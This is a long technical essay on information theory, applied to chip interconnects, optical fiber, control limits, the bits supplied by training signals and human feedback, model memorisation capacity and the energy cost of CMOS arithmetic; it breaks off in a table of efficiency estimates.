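In information theory, a channel is anything that takes an input X and produces an output Y whose probabilities depend on X. Examples include a wire, a radio link, a hard drive, and the clerk who miscopies 10% of coin tosses.

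How much gets through depends partly on what the sender puts in. When the clerk copied a coin that landed heads 90% of the time, the copy carried 0.21 bits per toss. With a fair coin, the copy has 1 bit of entropy per toss. The clerk's random errors account for 0.47 bits of that, so 0.53 bits are information about the coin. No other input does better, because a two-valued output can never have more than 1 bit of entropy. Channel capacity is this best case:

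C = max I(X;Y)

where the maximum is over all probability distributions of the input. For a binary channel that flips a fraction p of its bits,

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a binary channel flips each bit with probability p = 0.1, its capacity is 0.53 bits per use. At p = 0.5 the capacity is zero, because the output is independent of the input. At p = 1 it is one bit, because the receiver can flip every bit back.

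Using every symbol equally often doesn't always convey the most information. Shannon considered a channel with three symbols in which noise never affects the first but sometimes swaps the other two. If it swaps them 10% of the time, the sender conveys the most information by using the first symbol 41% of the time and the other two equally often for the rest, which gives 1.29 bits per symbol.

### The coding theorem

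The obvious defense against noise is repetition. If the sender transmits each bit three times over the 10% channel and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to 2.8%. Sending each bit five times lowers it to 0.9% but cuts the data rate to a fifth. With repetition, the error rate can approach zero only if the data rate does too.

Shannon showed that for every transmission rate below a channel's capacity, some code can make errors as rare as desired without lowering the rate. No code can do this at a rate above capacity.

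The method is to protect long blocks instead of single bits. In an example Shannon took from Richard Hamming, noise either leaves a block of seven binary digits alone or flips exactly one of them, and all eight possibilities are equally likely. Four digits carry data. The other three are checks, each chosen to make the number of 1s in a group of four digits even. The receiver repeats the three checks, and the pattern of failures gives the position of the wrong digit in binary. Three check digits are just enough to distinguish eight cases, so this code exactly reaches the channel's capacity of 4/7 of a bit per digit.

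Real noise is rarely so regular, and Shannon proved the general result without constructing a good code. Suppose a sender transmits blocks of 1,000 digits over the 10% channel. Noise flips about 100 digits in each block, in one of roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ likely patterns. Shannon assigned each possible message a random sequence of 1,000 digits. With 2⁵⁰⁰ possible messages, each block carries 500 bits, a little under the capacity of 531 bits.

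The receiver looks for a message whose sequence differs from the received one in about 100 places. The probability that a particular wrong message does so by chance is 2⁴⁶⁹/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁵³¹. With 2⁵⁰⁰ possible messages, the probability that at least one wrong message does so is about 2⁻³¹, or one in two billion.

That is too optimistic for a block this short. The number of flips typically varies by about 10 from block to block, and each extra flip uses up about 3 of the 31 bits of margin, so a sizable fraction of blocks would fail. With blocks of 100,000 digits, the margin is 3,100 bits and the typical variation uses up only about 300. For any rate below capacity, the margin eventually outgrows the variation as blocks get longer. Shannon's calculation gives the average over all random codes, so at least one code must do as well as the average.

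No receiver can search through 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages, so a usable code needs a structure that makes decoding fast. Long blocks also take time to fill and decode.

The other half of the theorem follows from an inequality that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. Suppose a sender transmits one of 2ⁿᴿ equally likely messages in n uses of the channel, and the receiver guesses wrong with probability P. How much uncertainty can remain after the guess? It takes at most one bit to settle whether the guess was right and, when it was wrong, at most nR bits more to identify the true message:

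H(M|Y) ≤ 1 + P nR

But n uses deliver at most nC bits, so at least nR − nC bits of uncertainty must remain. Putting the two together,

P ≥ 1 − C/R − 1/(nR)

At a rate of 0.6 bits per use over the 10% channel, at least 11% of long blocks must fail. The actual failure rate on this channel is higher and approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

### Bandwidth, power and noise

A wire carries a continuously varying voltage instead of 0s and 1s. A signal with a bandwidth of B hertz can take 2B independent values per second. If the signal has power S and the noise has power N, the received values spread over a range proportional to √(S + N), while noise blurs each one over a range proportional to √N. The receiver can therefore distinguish about √(1 + S/N) levels, which is worth ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per value. Multiplying by 2B gives the Shannon–Hartley formula:

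C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

The formula is exact when the noise follows a bell curve, is equally strong at every frequency in the band, and adds to the signal without depending on it.

When the signal is strong, doubling its power adds only about one bit per second of capacity for each hertz of bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth can nearly double the capacity, even though it also lets in more noise.

Thermal noise has a power of kT per hertz, so N = kTB. For small x, log₂(1 + x) is close to x/ln 2. As the bandwidth grows and the signal spreads ever more thinly across it, the capacity therefore rises toward a ceiling:

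B log₂(1 + S/kTB) → S/(kT ln 2)

Dividing the power by this rate shows that each bit needs at least kT ln 2 of received energy. A sender with limited bandwidth needs more. At r bits per second per hertz, the minimum is kT(2ʳ − 1)/r:

| Bits per second per hertz | Least received energy per bit |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.69 kT |
| 1 | 1.0 kT |
| 2 | 1.5 kT |
| 4 | 3.75 kT |
| 8 | 32 kT |

### Why sending a bit need not release heat

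The least energy per received bit equals the Landauer bound, kT ln 2, because both follow from the relation between energy and entropy. A receiver at temperature T that absorbs signal energy E gains at most E/T of entropy. One bit corresponds to k ln 2 of entropy, so the signal can carry at most E/(kT ln 2) bits.

The Landauer bound, however, applies to erasing a bit, whereas Shannon's formula gives the energy that must reach a receiver for it to distinguish a signal from additive noise. Shannon's derivation does not require that energy to become heat.

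Confusing the two made it seem natural that every logic step in a computer must dissipate about kT. Landauer recalls in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that physicists in the 1950s took it as "known" that sending a bit requires kT ln 2 of energy, and computers constantly send signals internally.

Landauer argued that communication in general has no such minimum energy. Reversible computers can move bits internally while giving off as little heat as desired. Physically moving a memory from one place to another is also a form of communication, and if storing a bit needs no minimum energy, neither does moving the memory.

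As a mechanism, he described a chain of memory cells, each holding a particle in an energy landscape that can slowly change from one valley to two and back. The next cell starts with one valley. As a ridge rises in its middle, a spring from the full cell nudges the new particle toward the matching side. The old cell then returns to a single valley while the new copy holds the old particle in place, so neither particle jumps. Friction falls as speed falls, so a slow chain releases very little heat, and packing the cells closely keeps up the data rate. An empty cell must separate successive bits. Otherwise, neighbors holding opposite values would cancel each other's pull on the particle between them, which would escape into twice the space and release kT ln 2.

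Shannon's formula doesn't apply to this chain because the noise doesn't simply add to the signal. When thermal motion disturbs a particle, it slides back to the bottom of its valley. Rare errors still occur, and correcting them releases heat in proportion to how often they happen. Landauer did not propose the scheme as practical, since it needs machinery along the whole link. The scheme does show that the limit of kT ln 2 per transmitted bit applies only to one class of channel, which includes ordinary wires.

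### Copper between AI chips

The fastest standard copper links between AI chips carry 224 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on each lane, which is a pair of wires. The OIF, an industry body, writes the specifications for these links, and *Next Generation CEI-448G Framework* (Liu, Tracy and colleagues, 2025) describes the one for cables of up to a meter. The sender sets the voltage to one of four levels 112 billion times a second, and each level represents two bits. This scheme, called PAM4, needs 56 gigahertz of bandwidth at that rate.

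With those numbers, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives log₂(1 + S/N) = 4, so the signal-to-noise ratio must be at least 15. PAM4 needs more in practice. The connector manufacturer Molex's white paper *Performance Evaluation and Modulation Strategies for 448G Interconnects* gives a requirement of 19 decibels, a ratio of 79, for an error rate of one bit in about 42,000. (Ten decibels is a factor of ten.) At that ratio, a 56-gigahertz channel has a capacity of 354 Gb/s, so the lane runs at 63% of capacity. An error-correcting code then reduces the error rate to one in 10¹⁵ or better and takes up about 6% of the bits.

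Part of the gap comes from using evenly spaced, equally likely voltage levels, which loses up to about 1.5 decibels compared with the ideal bell-curve signal. Better codes could recover some of the rest. Workshop slides from the OIF (2025) show one lowering the required signal-to-noise ratio by more than a decibel. But stronger codes add delay. Those considered in *OIF CEI-448Gbps Fast and Furious Signaling Spec Development* (Klempa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) take 50 to 200 nanoseconds, while the signal crosses a one-meter cable in about 5. Chips that train a model together have to wait for one another at each step, so designers may well prefer a faster code to a more efficient one.

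Real lanes suffer from reflections at connectors and crosstalk from neighboring wires as well as thermal noise. Thermal noise over 56 gigahertz amounts to 0.23 nanowatts. The OIF's long lanes may lose 40 decibels at the top of their band, leaving one part in 10,000 of the power. If a lane sent one milliwatt and lost that much at every frequency, thermal noise alone would still allow about 490 Gb/s. Reflections and crosstalk grow in step with the signals, so turning up the power on every lane doesn't help against them.

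The industry now wants 448 Gb/s per lane. Keeping four levels would take twice the bandwidth. More levels would need less bandwidth, but they sit closer together, so noise confuses them more easily. The last column uses Molex's figures for the same error rate as before:

| Voltage levels | Bits per symbol | Bandwidth | Least S/N (Shannon) | S/N needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 112 GHz | 15 | 79 |
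| 6 | about 2.5 | 90 GHz | 31 | 182 |
| 8 | 3 | 75 GHz | 63 | 324 |

Each scheme needs five to six times the theoretical minimum, so adding levels trades one scarce resource for another without bringing the lane any closer to capacity.

Connectors are the immediate obstacle. According to Liu, Tracy and their co-authors, unused metal stubs on the connector pins resonate at high frequencies and limit most channels to about 90 gigahertz, which rules out four signal levels. Molex tested its alternatives on real connectors with half a meter of cable. Six levels worked with about 1.6 decibels of margin, and eight levels worked with almost none.

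Shannon's limit would allow 448 Gb/s through the same connectors. With a bandwidth of 90 GHz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 79, capacity is 569 Gb/s. If the ratio fell to 40, capacity would still be 482 Gb/s. Running at 448 Gb/s, so close to capacity, would take much heavier coding than designers currently accept.

Connectors are also improving. By June 2025, cables attached directly to the chip package had passed 106 gigahertz in tests. The OIF began work on its 448 Gb/s specifications in February 2026 and had not chosen the number of levels by mid-March. *MediaTek sees SerDes 448G as copper's final battleground* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August the chip designer MediaTek was about halfway through developing its own 448 Gb/s circuits.

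Much of the increase in data rates so far has come from shortening the links. The OIF's target for copper cable was 3 meters at 56 Gb/s, 2 meters at 112 Gb/s and 1 meter at 224 Gb/s. Data centers use optical links for longer distances.

### Optical fiber

A fiber with 5 terahertz of usable spectrum has about 90 times the bandwidth of the 224 Gb/s copper lane. If it carries signals in two polarizations, each using the full spectrum at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a total capacity of 67 terabits per second.

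The noise in optical fiber is also different. The thermal formula fails once a photon's energy exceeds kT, which happens above about 6 terahertz at 300 kelvin. A photon in a typical fiber link carries about 31 kT, and on long routes most of the noise comes from the amplifiers that restore the fading light.

Strong light also slightly changes the optical properties of the glass, so signals at different wavelengths distort one another. In a standard approximation, this interference grows as the cube of the power P. If the amplifier noise is N, the signal-to-noise ratio is

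P/(N + aP³)

where a depends on the fiber. The ratio peaks when the interference is half the amplifier noise. Doubling the power beyond that point lowers the ratio by 40%. *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* (Mitra and Stark, 2001) analyzed this effect, which engineers often call the nonlinear Shannon limit.

The name is misleading, because the peak comes from treating interference as if it were random noise. In principle the interference is predictable, and a receiver with access to all the signals could undo much of it. True capacity can't fall as the permitted power rises, since a sender in control of every wavelength can always use less power than permitted. *Upper Bound on the Capacity of a Cascade* (2015) shows that, in a model of the fiber as a chain of nonlinear and noisy steps, capacity per hertz never exceeds log₂(1 + S/N). *New Lower Bounds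 on the Capacity of Optical Fiber Channels* (2021) improves both the choice of signals and their detection, which raises the rate known to be achievable. The exact capacity at high power is still unknown, so nobody can say precisely how close the best long-distance links are to it.

Even a large reduction in interference would bring only a modest gain in capacity. In the approximation above, removing seven-eighths of the interference lets the sender double the power and the signal-to-noise ratio, which adds 15% to the capacity of the 67-terabit fiber. *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands* (2015) similarly argues that such methods can't keep up with growing traffic.

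Short fiber links inside a data center are far from this regime. They generally encode data only in the brightness of the light, often using four levels, as copper links do. One such beam at 448 Gb/s would use less than 1% of the 67 Tb/s in the example. The electronics at the two ends limit the data rate, and adding wavelengths would use more of the fiber's capacity.

### Getting around a full channel

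Capacity limits a single channel with a given bandwidth, power and noise, so designers can carry more data by adding channels. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, has 36 links to other Rubin chips, each with a nominal rate of 400 Gb/s, according to SemiAnalysis. Together they could carry 14.4 Tb/s.

Parallel lanes can save energy. A lane that carries 4 bits per second per hertz needs at least 3.75 kT of received energy per bit. Splitting the traffic between two lanes of the same bandwidth means each carries 2 bits per second per hertz, which lowers the minimum to 1.5 kT per bit. Actual links use far more than either figure, mostly in their circuits. Space limits how many lanes a link can have. Liu, Tracy and their co-authors list the size of the chip package, the wiring on the circuit board and the bulk of connectors and cables as the constraints. Packing wires more tightly also increases crosstalk.

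Compression reduces the load on a channel without changing its capacity. Each toss of the biased coin contains 0.47 bits, and the clerk's copy carried only 0.21 of them. But the clerk's capacity is 0.53 bits per symbol, so if someone compressed a long record of tosses and then encoded it against errors, the clerk could pass on the whole record almost perfectly, writing no more symbols than there were tosses.

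AI systems can also discard information before sending it. Switching from FP16 to FP4 lets the same lane carry four times as many numbers in the same time, if the model still works well enough with the coarser rounding. A chip can also recompute a value from data it already holds instead of fetching it. In Shannon's example, a receiver with a program for computing the digits of π needs no channel to get them.

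## What limited information means for learning and control

A model that learns from data and a controller that steers a machine both depend on information that arrives through a channel. The channel's capacity limits how much information they receive, and other theorems describe limits on what they can do with it.

### Processing can't add information about the source

Suppose W is what someone wants to know about, X is data about W, and Y is anything computed from X alone. The data processing inequality states that

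I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

To prove it, write the information that X and Y together carry about W in two ways:

I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

Here I(W;Y|X) is the information Y adds about W when X is already known. It is zero because Y depends on W only through X. The last term can't be negative, so I(W;X) is at least as large as I(W;Y).

The clerk who miscopies 10% of fair coin tosses passes on 0.53 bits per toss. If a second clerk with the same error rate copies the first clerk's record, the new copy is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits per toss. No later clerk can recover the lost information without access to the original tosses.

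AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The inequality seems to make this and much other useful computation pointless. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to an assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. For such an observer, AlphaZero's games add nothing because the rules already determine the best move in every position, but no real observer can work out those moves directly from the rules.

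Their alternative gives the observer a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within the limit and assign probabilities to the data X, choose the one that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

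A pseudorandom generator shows how far these measures can depart from Shannon's. It might stretch 256 random bits into a million bits that no fast program can tell from random ones. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. Its epiplexity is close to zero, since a fast observer finds no pattern to learn. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as modern cryptography does.)

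Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells and updated every cell 48 times by a fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its two neighbors. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned one rule almost at once, made no progress on another, and kept slowly improving on a third. All three rules are equally short and were applied the same number of times, so the amount of computation doesn't determine how much there is to learn from its results. Epiplexity, the measure of this learnable structure, is still rough, because two ways of estimating it typically differ several-fold. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

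None of this avoids the inequality when W is a fact about the outside world. A model can derive new theorems from axioms it has, but it can't calculate the result of a coin toss it has no data about.

### Control needs information

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, set out the law of requisite variety. Suppose one of eight equally likely disturbances hits a machine, and a regulator has two possible responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. At least four of the eight disturbances must meet the same response, so at least four outcomes remain possible. In bits,

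H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

Ashby's law limits a regulator by the variety of its responses. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a matching limit for what a controller observes. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system, like a timer that runs a heater for an hour every morning. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures first. If X is the system's state before the action, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's reading, then

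H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

where ΔH(open) is the most entropy that any one fixed action can remove, whatever the starting distribution. Each bit of information therefore improves on open-loop control by at most one bit.

The proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller that has taken its reading as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of states. The reading leaves an average uncertainty of H(X|C), and the action removes at most ΔH(open) of it. Someone who knows the reading is therefore left with at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open), and someone who doesn't know it is at least as uncertain on average. Subtracting this lower bound from H(X) gives the theorem.

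A standard example is a controller that can only flip a bit or leave it alone. Neither action lowers the entropy of a random bit, so ΔH(open), the entropy reduction possible without a sensor, is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips every 1 and removes the full bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the final bit is also wrong 10% of the time, so the controller removes 0.53 bits, which equals the information the sensor supplied. A reset removes the full bit without a sensor, but it has to release heat.

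A controller can also waste information. Suppose a robot arm's position error and its sensor's noise have equal variance, and both follow bell curves. The reading carries half a bit about the error. If the controller corrects by the full reading, it replaces the arm's error with the sensor's, and the variance stays the same. Correcting by half the reading halves the variance, which reduces the error's entropy by the full half bit.

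Reducing entropy is necessary for control but doesn't guarantee the right result. With a sensor that is always wrong, the bit controller would reduce the final entropy to zero but produce a 1 every time instead of the target 0.

### Keeping an unstable system stable

Some systems generate new uncertainty continuously. Take a system whose position x doubles at every step, and a controller that knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. One step later the interval is 2L wide. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains x, and the controller can then shift that part back to the center. If unpredictable disturbances add w to the width at each step,

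L(next) = 2L/2ᴿ + w

With one bit per step, the width grows by w every step, and it would stay constant only if nothing disturbed the system. With two bits, it settles at 2w. Alternating between one-bit and two-bit messages averages 1.5 bits per step and keeps the width between 3w and 4w. Any average above one bit per step is enough to keep the width bounded.

The general result is the data-rate theorem. A linear system may have several independent directions in which deviations grow, each by its own factor λ per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states that the smallest sufficient capacity for a noise-free system is the sum of log₂ λ over those directions. Directions in which deviations shrink on their own require no information. A similar rule holds for chaotic systems, which magnify small differences. Touchette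 and Lloyd showed that if every action available to a controller stretches uncertainty by a factor of at least 2ᵃ per step, the controller must gather at least *a* bits per step.

The required rates can be low. When a weight balanced on top of a one-meter rod starts to tip, its tilt grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.32 seconds. Keeping it upright takes at least 4.5 bits of information per second.

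Noise in the channel makes the problem harder than Shannon's theorem alone would suggest. Reliable codes need long blocks, and an unstable system keeps drifting while the controller waits for a block to arrive. If a channel loses 30% of its messages and the position doubles at every step, each lost message quadruples the squared error. Since 0.3 × 4 is more than 1, the average squared error grows without limit, even if each message carries 100 bits and the channel's capacity is therefore 70 bits per step. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, therefore measure a channel by how quickly the chance of error falls as the receiver waits longer. They show that over most noisy channels the probability of a large deviation can at best fall as a power of its size, so occasional large deviations are unavoidable.

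### What training signals supply

In pre-training, the first stage of learning, a language model predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Seeing the actual next token gives the model log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability it had assigned to that token. An untrained model that considers 100,000 tokens equally likely gets 16.6 bits from each one. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, puts the information received at up to 16 bits per token early in pre-training and about 3 for most of it. Some of this information isn't worth learning. For example, when a text continues "Bob's favorite color is" with "green", the model receives information about Bob that it will probably never use.

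In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and then receives a reward. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, and less if either result is more likely. Dwarkesh Patel compares the two methods in the essay *bits per sample*, using a question with a one-token answer:

| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from pass/fail |
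|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

Patel's formulas also imply that pass/fail feedback is more informative than seeing the answer when the pass rate is above 50%. At 90%, they give 0.47 bits for pass/fail and only 0.15 for seeing the answer. This can't be right as a comparison of averages, because anyone who sees the answer can work out whether an attempt was correct, so by the data processing inequality the answer is at least as informative. The 0.15 bits covers only the case in which the model's most likely answer is correct. If the model's probabilities are accurate, including the cases in which that answer is wrong raises the average to at least 0.47 bits.

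Patel's main point still holds, because a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from being told it failed. This explains why developers pre-train first and match the difficulty of problems to the model's ability. It also helps explain why self-play works, since an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half.

Reinforcement learning gives a model little information in total. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit per attempt, so a training run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts and so received at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines tested whether a few trainable parameters are enough to learn from so little information by freezing a model's weights and training only a small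 add-on, called a LoRA adapter. Even the smallest standard adapter, with about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, learned as well from rewards as the full model did.

The one-bit limit applies to the pass/fail signal, not to reinforcement learning in general. A written critique can also explain what went wrong. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that adding written critiques cut training steps by more than half, though it assumes that the critiques carry extra information and does not measure how much.

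### What a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a model's parameters can hold in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains exactly 704 bits, and because it is random, a model can predict it only by memorizing it. If someone can use the trained model to encode a string in 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604.

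The total information stored rose with the number of strings, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the added bits stored nothing. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2 bits per parameter in adapters.

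If the limit of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per training token. Such a model can keep only a tiny part of its training text word for word and has to rely on patterns that many texts share.

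### Ten bits per second

People who give a model feedback are also an information channel. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports that the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks including typing, perception and memory, and found rates of around 10 bits per second in all of them. For example, a fast typist at 120 words per minute produces about 10 characters per second, and English carries roughly one bit per character for a reader who can predict it well, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second.

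The estimate counts only information that changes the result of the task. In typing, for example, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, among other critics, object that this leaves out the rapid corrections by which the brain controls the body. The data-rate theorem supports their objection. A standing person is roughly a one-meter inverted pendulum, so staying upright while typing takes several more bits per second, though the stiffness of the ankles reduces that number. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast a person can express deliberate choices to a machine, but not of everything the brain does.

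At that rate, a person working 2,000 hours a year supplies 7.2 × 10⁷ bits, or about 9 megabytes. Typical feedback uses very little of this. A rater who chooses the better of two answers once a minute supplies at most 120,000 bits a year, or 15 kilobytes.

Raters' choices give a model more information when it can't already predict them. If it is already 95% sure which of two answers a person will prefer, asking yields only 0.29 bits on average. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a system that estimates its own uncertainty and uses that estimate to choose which comparisons to show raters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. Part of the gain came from other changes, such as updating the model continuously as labels arrived. The researchers expect a thousandfold gain at a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

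| Source or store | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 choices between two answers | at most 2 × 10⁴ | 2.5 kilobytes |
| Rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | at most 5.3 × 10⁶ | 660 kilobytes |
| One person's working year | 7.2 × 10⁷ | 9 megabytes |
| Capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Ten trillion tokens of text at 3 bits each | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.8 terabytes |

### Large effects from few bits

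Human feedback and rewards can strongly influence a model despite these small totals, because the number of bits in a message doesn't limit the size of its effect. A one-bit signal can shut down a power station. In a model, a few bits can select among behaviors already learned in pre-training. For example, if a model solves a problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, about 10 bits are enough to identify the correct solution.

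Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested how small a useful update can be in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They froze the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers, each controlling the strength of a fixed, random pattern of changes to the weights. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, so by the data processing inequality, the finished model could contain at most 208 bits of information from the training problems, apart from any that came through choices such as the learning rate.

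Reinforcement learning with these 13 numbers raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%. The group attributes the difference to the many bits of information in a worked solution that describe irrelevant wording, which training can't separate from the bits that matter, whereas a reward depends only on success.

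The jump of 15 points probably exaggerates the gain in ability. In a second set of experiments, the untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K, so some of the improvement in the first set may have come from learning the expected answer format. The second set is more convincing because it covered six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K. Training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55%. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pre-training, which would make the result less impressive as learning but would fit the idea that the few bits select something the model already contains.

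Short updates can also come with a guarantee of accuracy on new problems. An update of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible versions, so if b is small compared with the number of training problems, luck is unlikely to explain a high score. In *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the investment firm Bridgewater compressed the training gains of a 4-billion-parameter model into a few kilobytes. On four kinds of task, the accuracy it could guarantee on new problems, with 95% confidence, was 9% to 51% above the original model's. But Bridgewater trained a larger update first, then trained a small one to imitate it. Skipping the larger update lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15% on average, so an update that takes few bits to describe may still be hard to find.

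Selection works only if the model already contains something suitable to select. A thousand random ten-digit numbers contain about 33,000 bits, so no 26-byte (208-bit) update could teach them to a model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, applies the same reasoning to skills. It argues that rewards improve a strong language model within tens or hundreds of steps because the required change is small and the reward is aimed directly at it. Earlier programs that learned Atari games from rewards alone, with no pre-training, needed enormous amounts of play.

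A low-capacity channel is a bigger problem when someone has to keep correcting a system. If a machine makes 1,000 independent and unpredictable yes/no errors per second, a person who supplies 10 bits per second can remove at most 1% of that uncertainty by direct correction. The person can still stop the machine with a single bit, or leave the corrections to an automatic controller that has its own sensors.

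## The energy cost of arithmetic in silicon chips

Training a model on such signals and then running it mostly involves multiplying and adding numbers. A current AI chip uses about 50 femtojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) for each 4-bit operation, roughly 17 million times the Landauer bound. Nearly all of this gap comes from how CMOS, the technology used in today's silicon chips, represents and moves bits.

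### Where the energy goes

A CMOS logic gate is a few transistors that connect an output wire to either the supply voltage V or ground. Charging and then discharging the wire releases CV² of heat, where C is the combined capacitance of the wire and the transistors it controls.

Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but a wire's capacitance per unit length hardly changes with scale, because thinner wires also sit closer together. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate this capacitance at about 2 picofarads per centimeter and found no meaningful reduction in industry data from 2007 to 2022. At 0.7 volts, charging and draining one micrometer of wire therefore dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 34,000 times the Landauer bound. Better insulation between the wires could lower the capacitance by at most a factor of about four,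 the ratio of silicon dioxide's permittivity to that of a vacuum.

Ho and colleagues show that leakage, which adds to the switching energy, depends heavily on the type of transistor. If each of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, leaked 10 nanoamperes, an older estimate, leakage would use 520 of the chip's 700 watts. With the figure for a newer design, in which the gate wraps around a fin of silicon, leakage would use only a hundredth of a watt. But that figure comes from a transistor meant for ultra-low-power devices, and faster transistors leak much more. The true share for an AI chip lies between these extremes, and Ho and colleagues conclude that switching uses most of the energy.

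### Why the voltage can't fall much further

Halving the supply voltage cuts the switching energy to a quarter, so lowering the voltage is the most effective way to save energy. Thermal motion limits how low it can go. A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier against electrons, and the current that still gets through falls exponentially as the barrier rises, like the error rate of a stored bit. At 300 kelvin, this current drops at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts of control voltage, so a low supply voltage leaves little difference between the on and off currents.

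A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a signal passes through 20 gates in each clock cycle, and each gate charges and drains its wire in one cycle out of ten. A gate takes a time of about CV/I(on) to switch, where I(on) is the current through a transistor that is on, so the cycle lasts about 20 times as long. Throughout the cycle the gate leaks a current I(off). Its average energy per cycle is then

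energy ≈ CV² × (0.1 + 20 × I(off)/I(on))

At 0.2 volts, an ideal transistor carries about 2,150 times as much current when on as when off, and leakage adds 9% to the switching energy. At 0.1 volts, the ratio is 46, and leakage takes over four times as much energy as switching. The total energy is lowest near 0.15 volts, where it is about 7% of its value at 0.7 volts.

Real transistors need more than 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, which raises the best voltage. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a minimum near 0.2 volts for a 16-bit multiplier. They also cite a theoretical floor of 36 millivolts, below which a gate can no longer switch reliably between two states, but consider it unrealistic for complex chips.

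A chip at its most efficient voltage would also be very slow, because the current that charges its wires falls with the voltage. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to limit leakage and 0.3 volts to drive enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would only halve the energy per switch.

### The 2023 estimate of a ceiling

Ho and colleagues combined these constraints to estimate the highest energy efficiency that CMOS could reach. They modeled the energy of a 4-bit operation as

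energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × V²)

They assumed that each transistor switch charges one wire, and gave every quantity a range for a chip built entirely for efficiency:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches (and wires) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 20 pF | 200 pF |
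| Average length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

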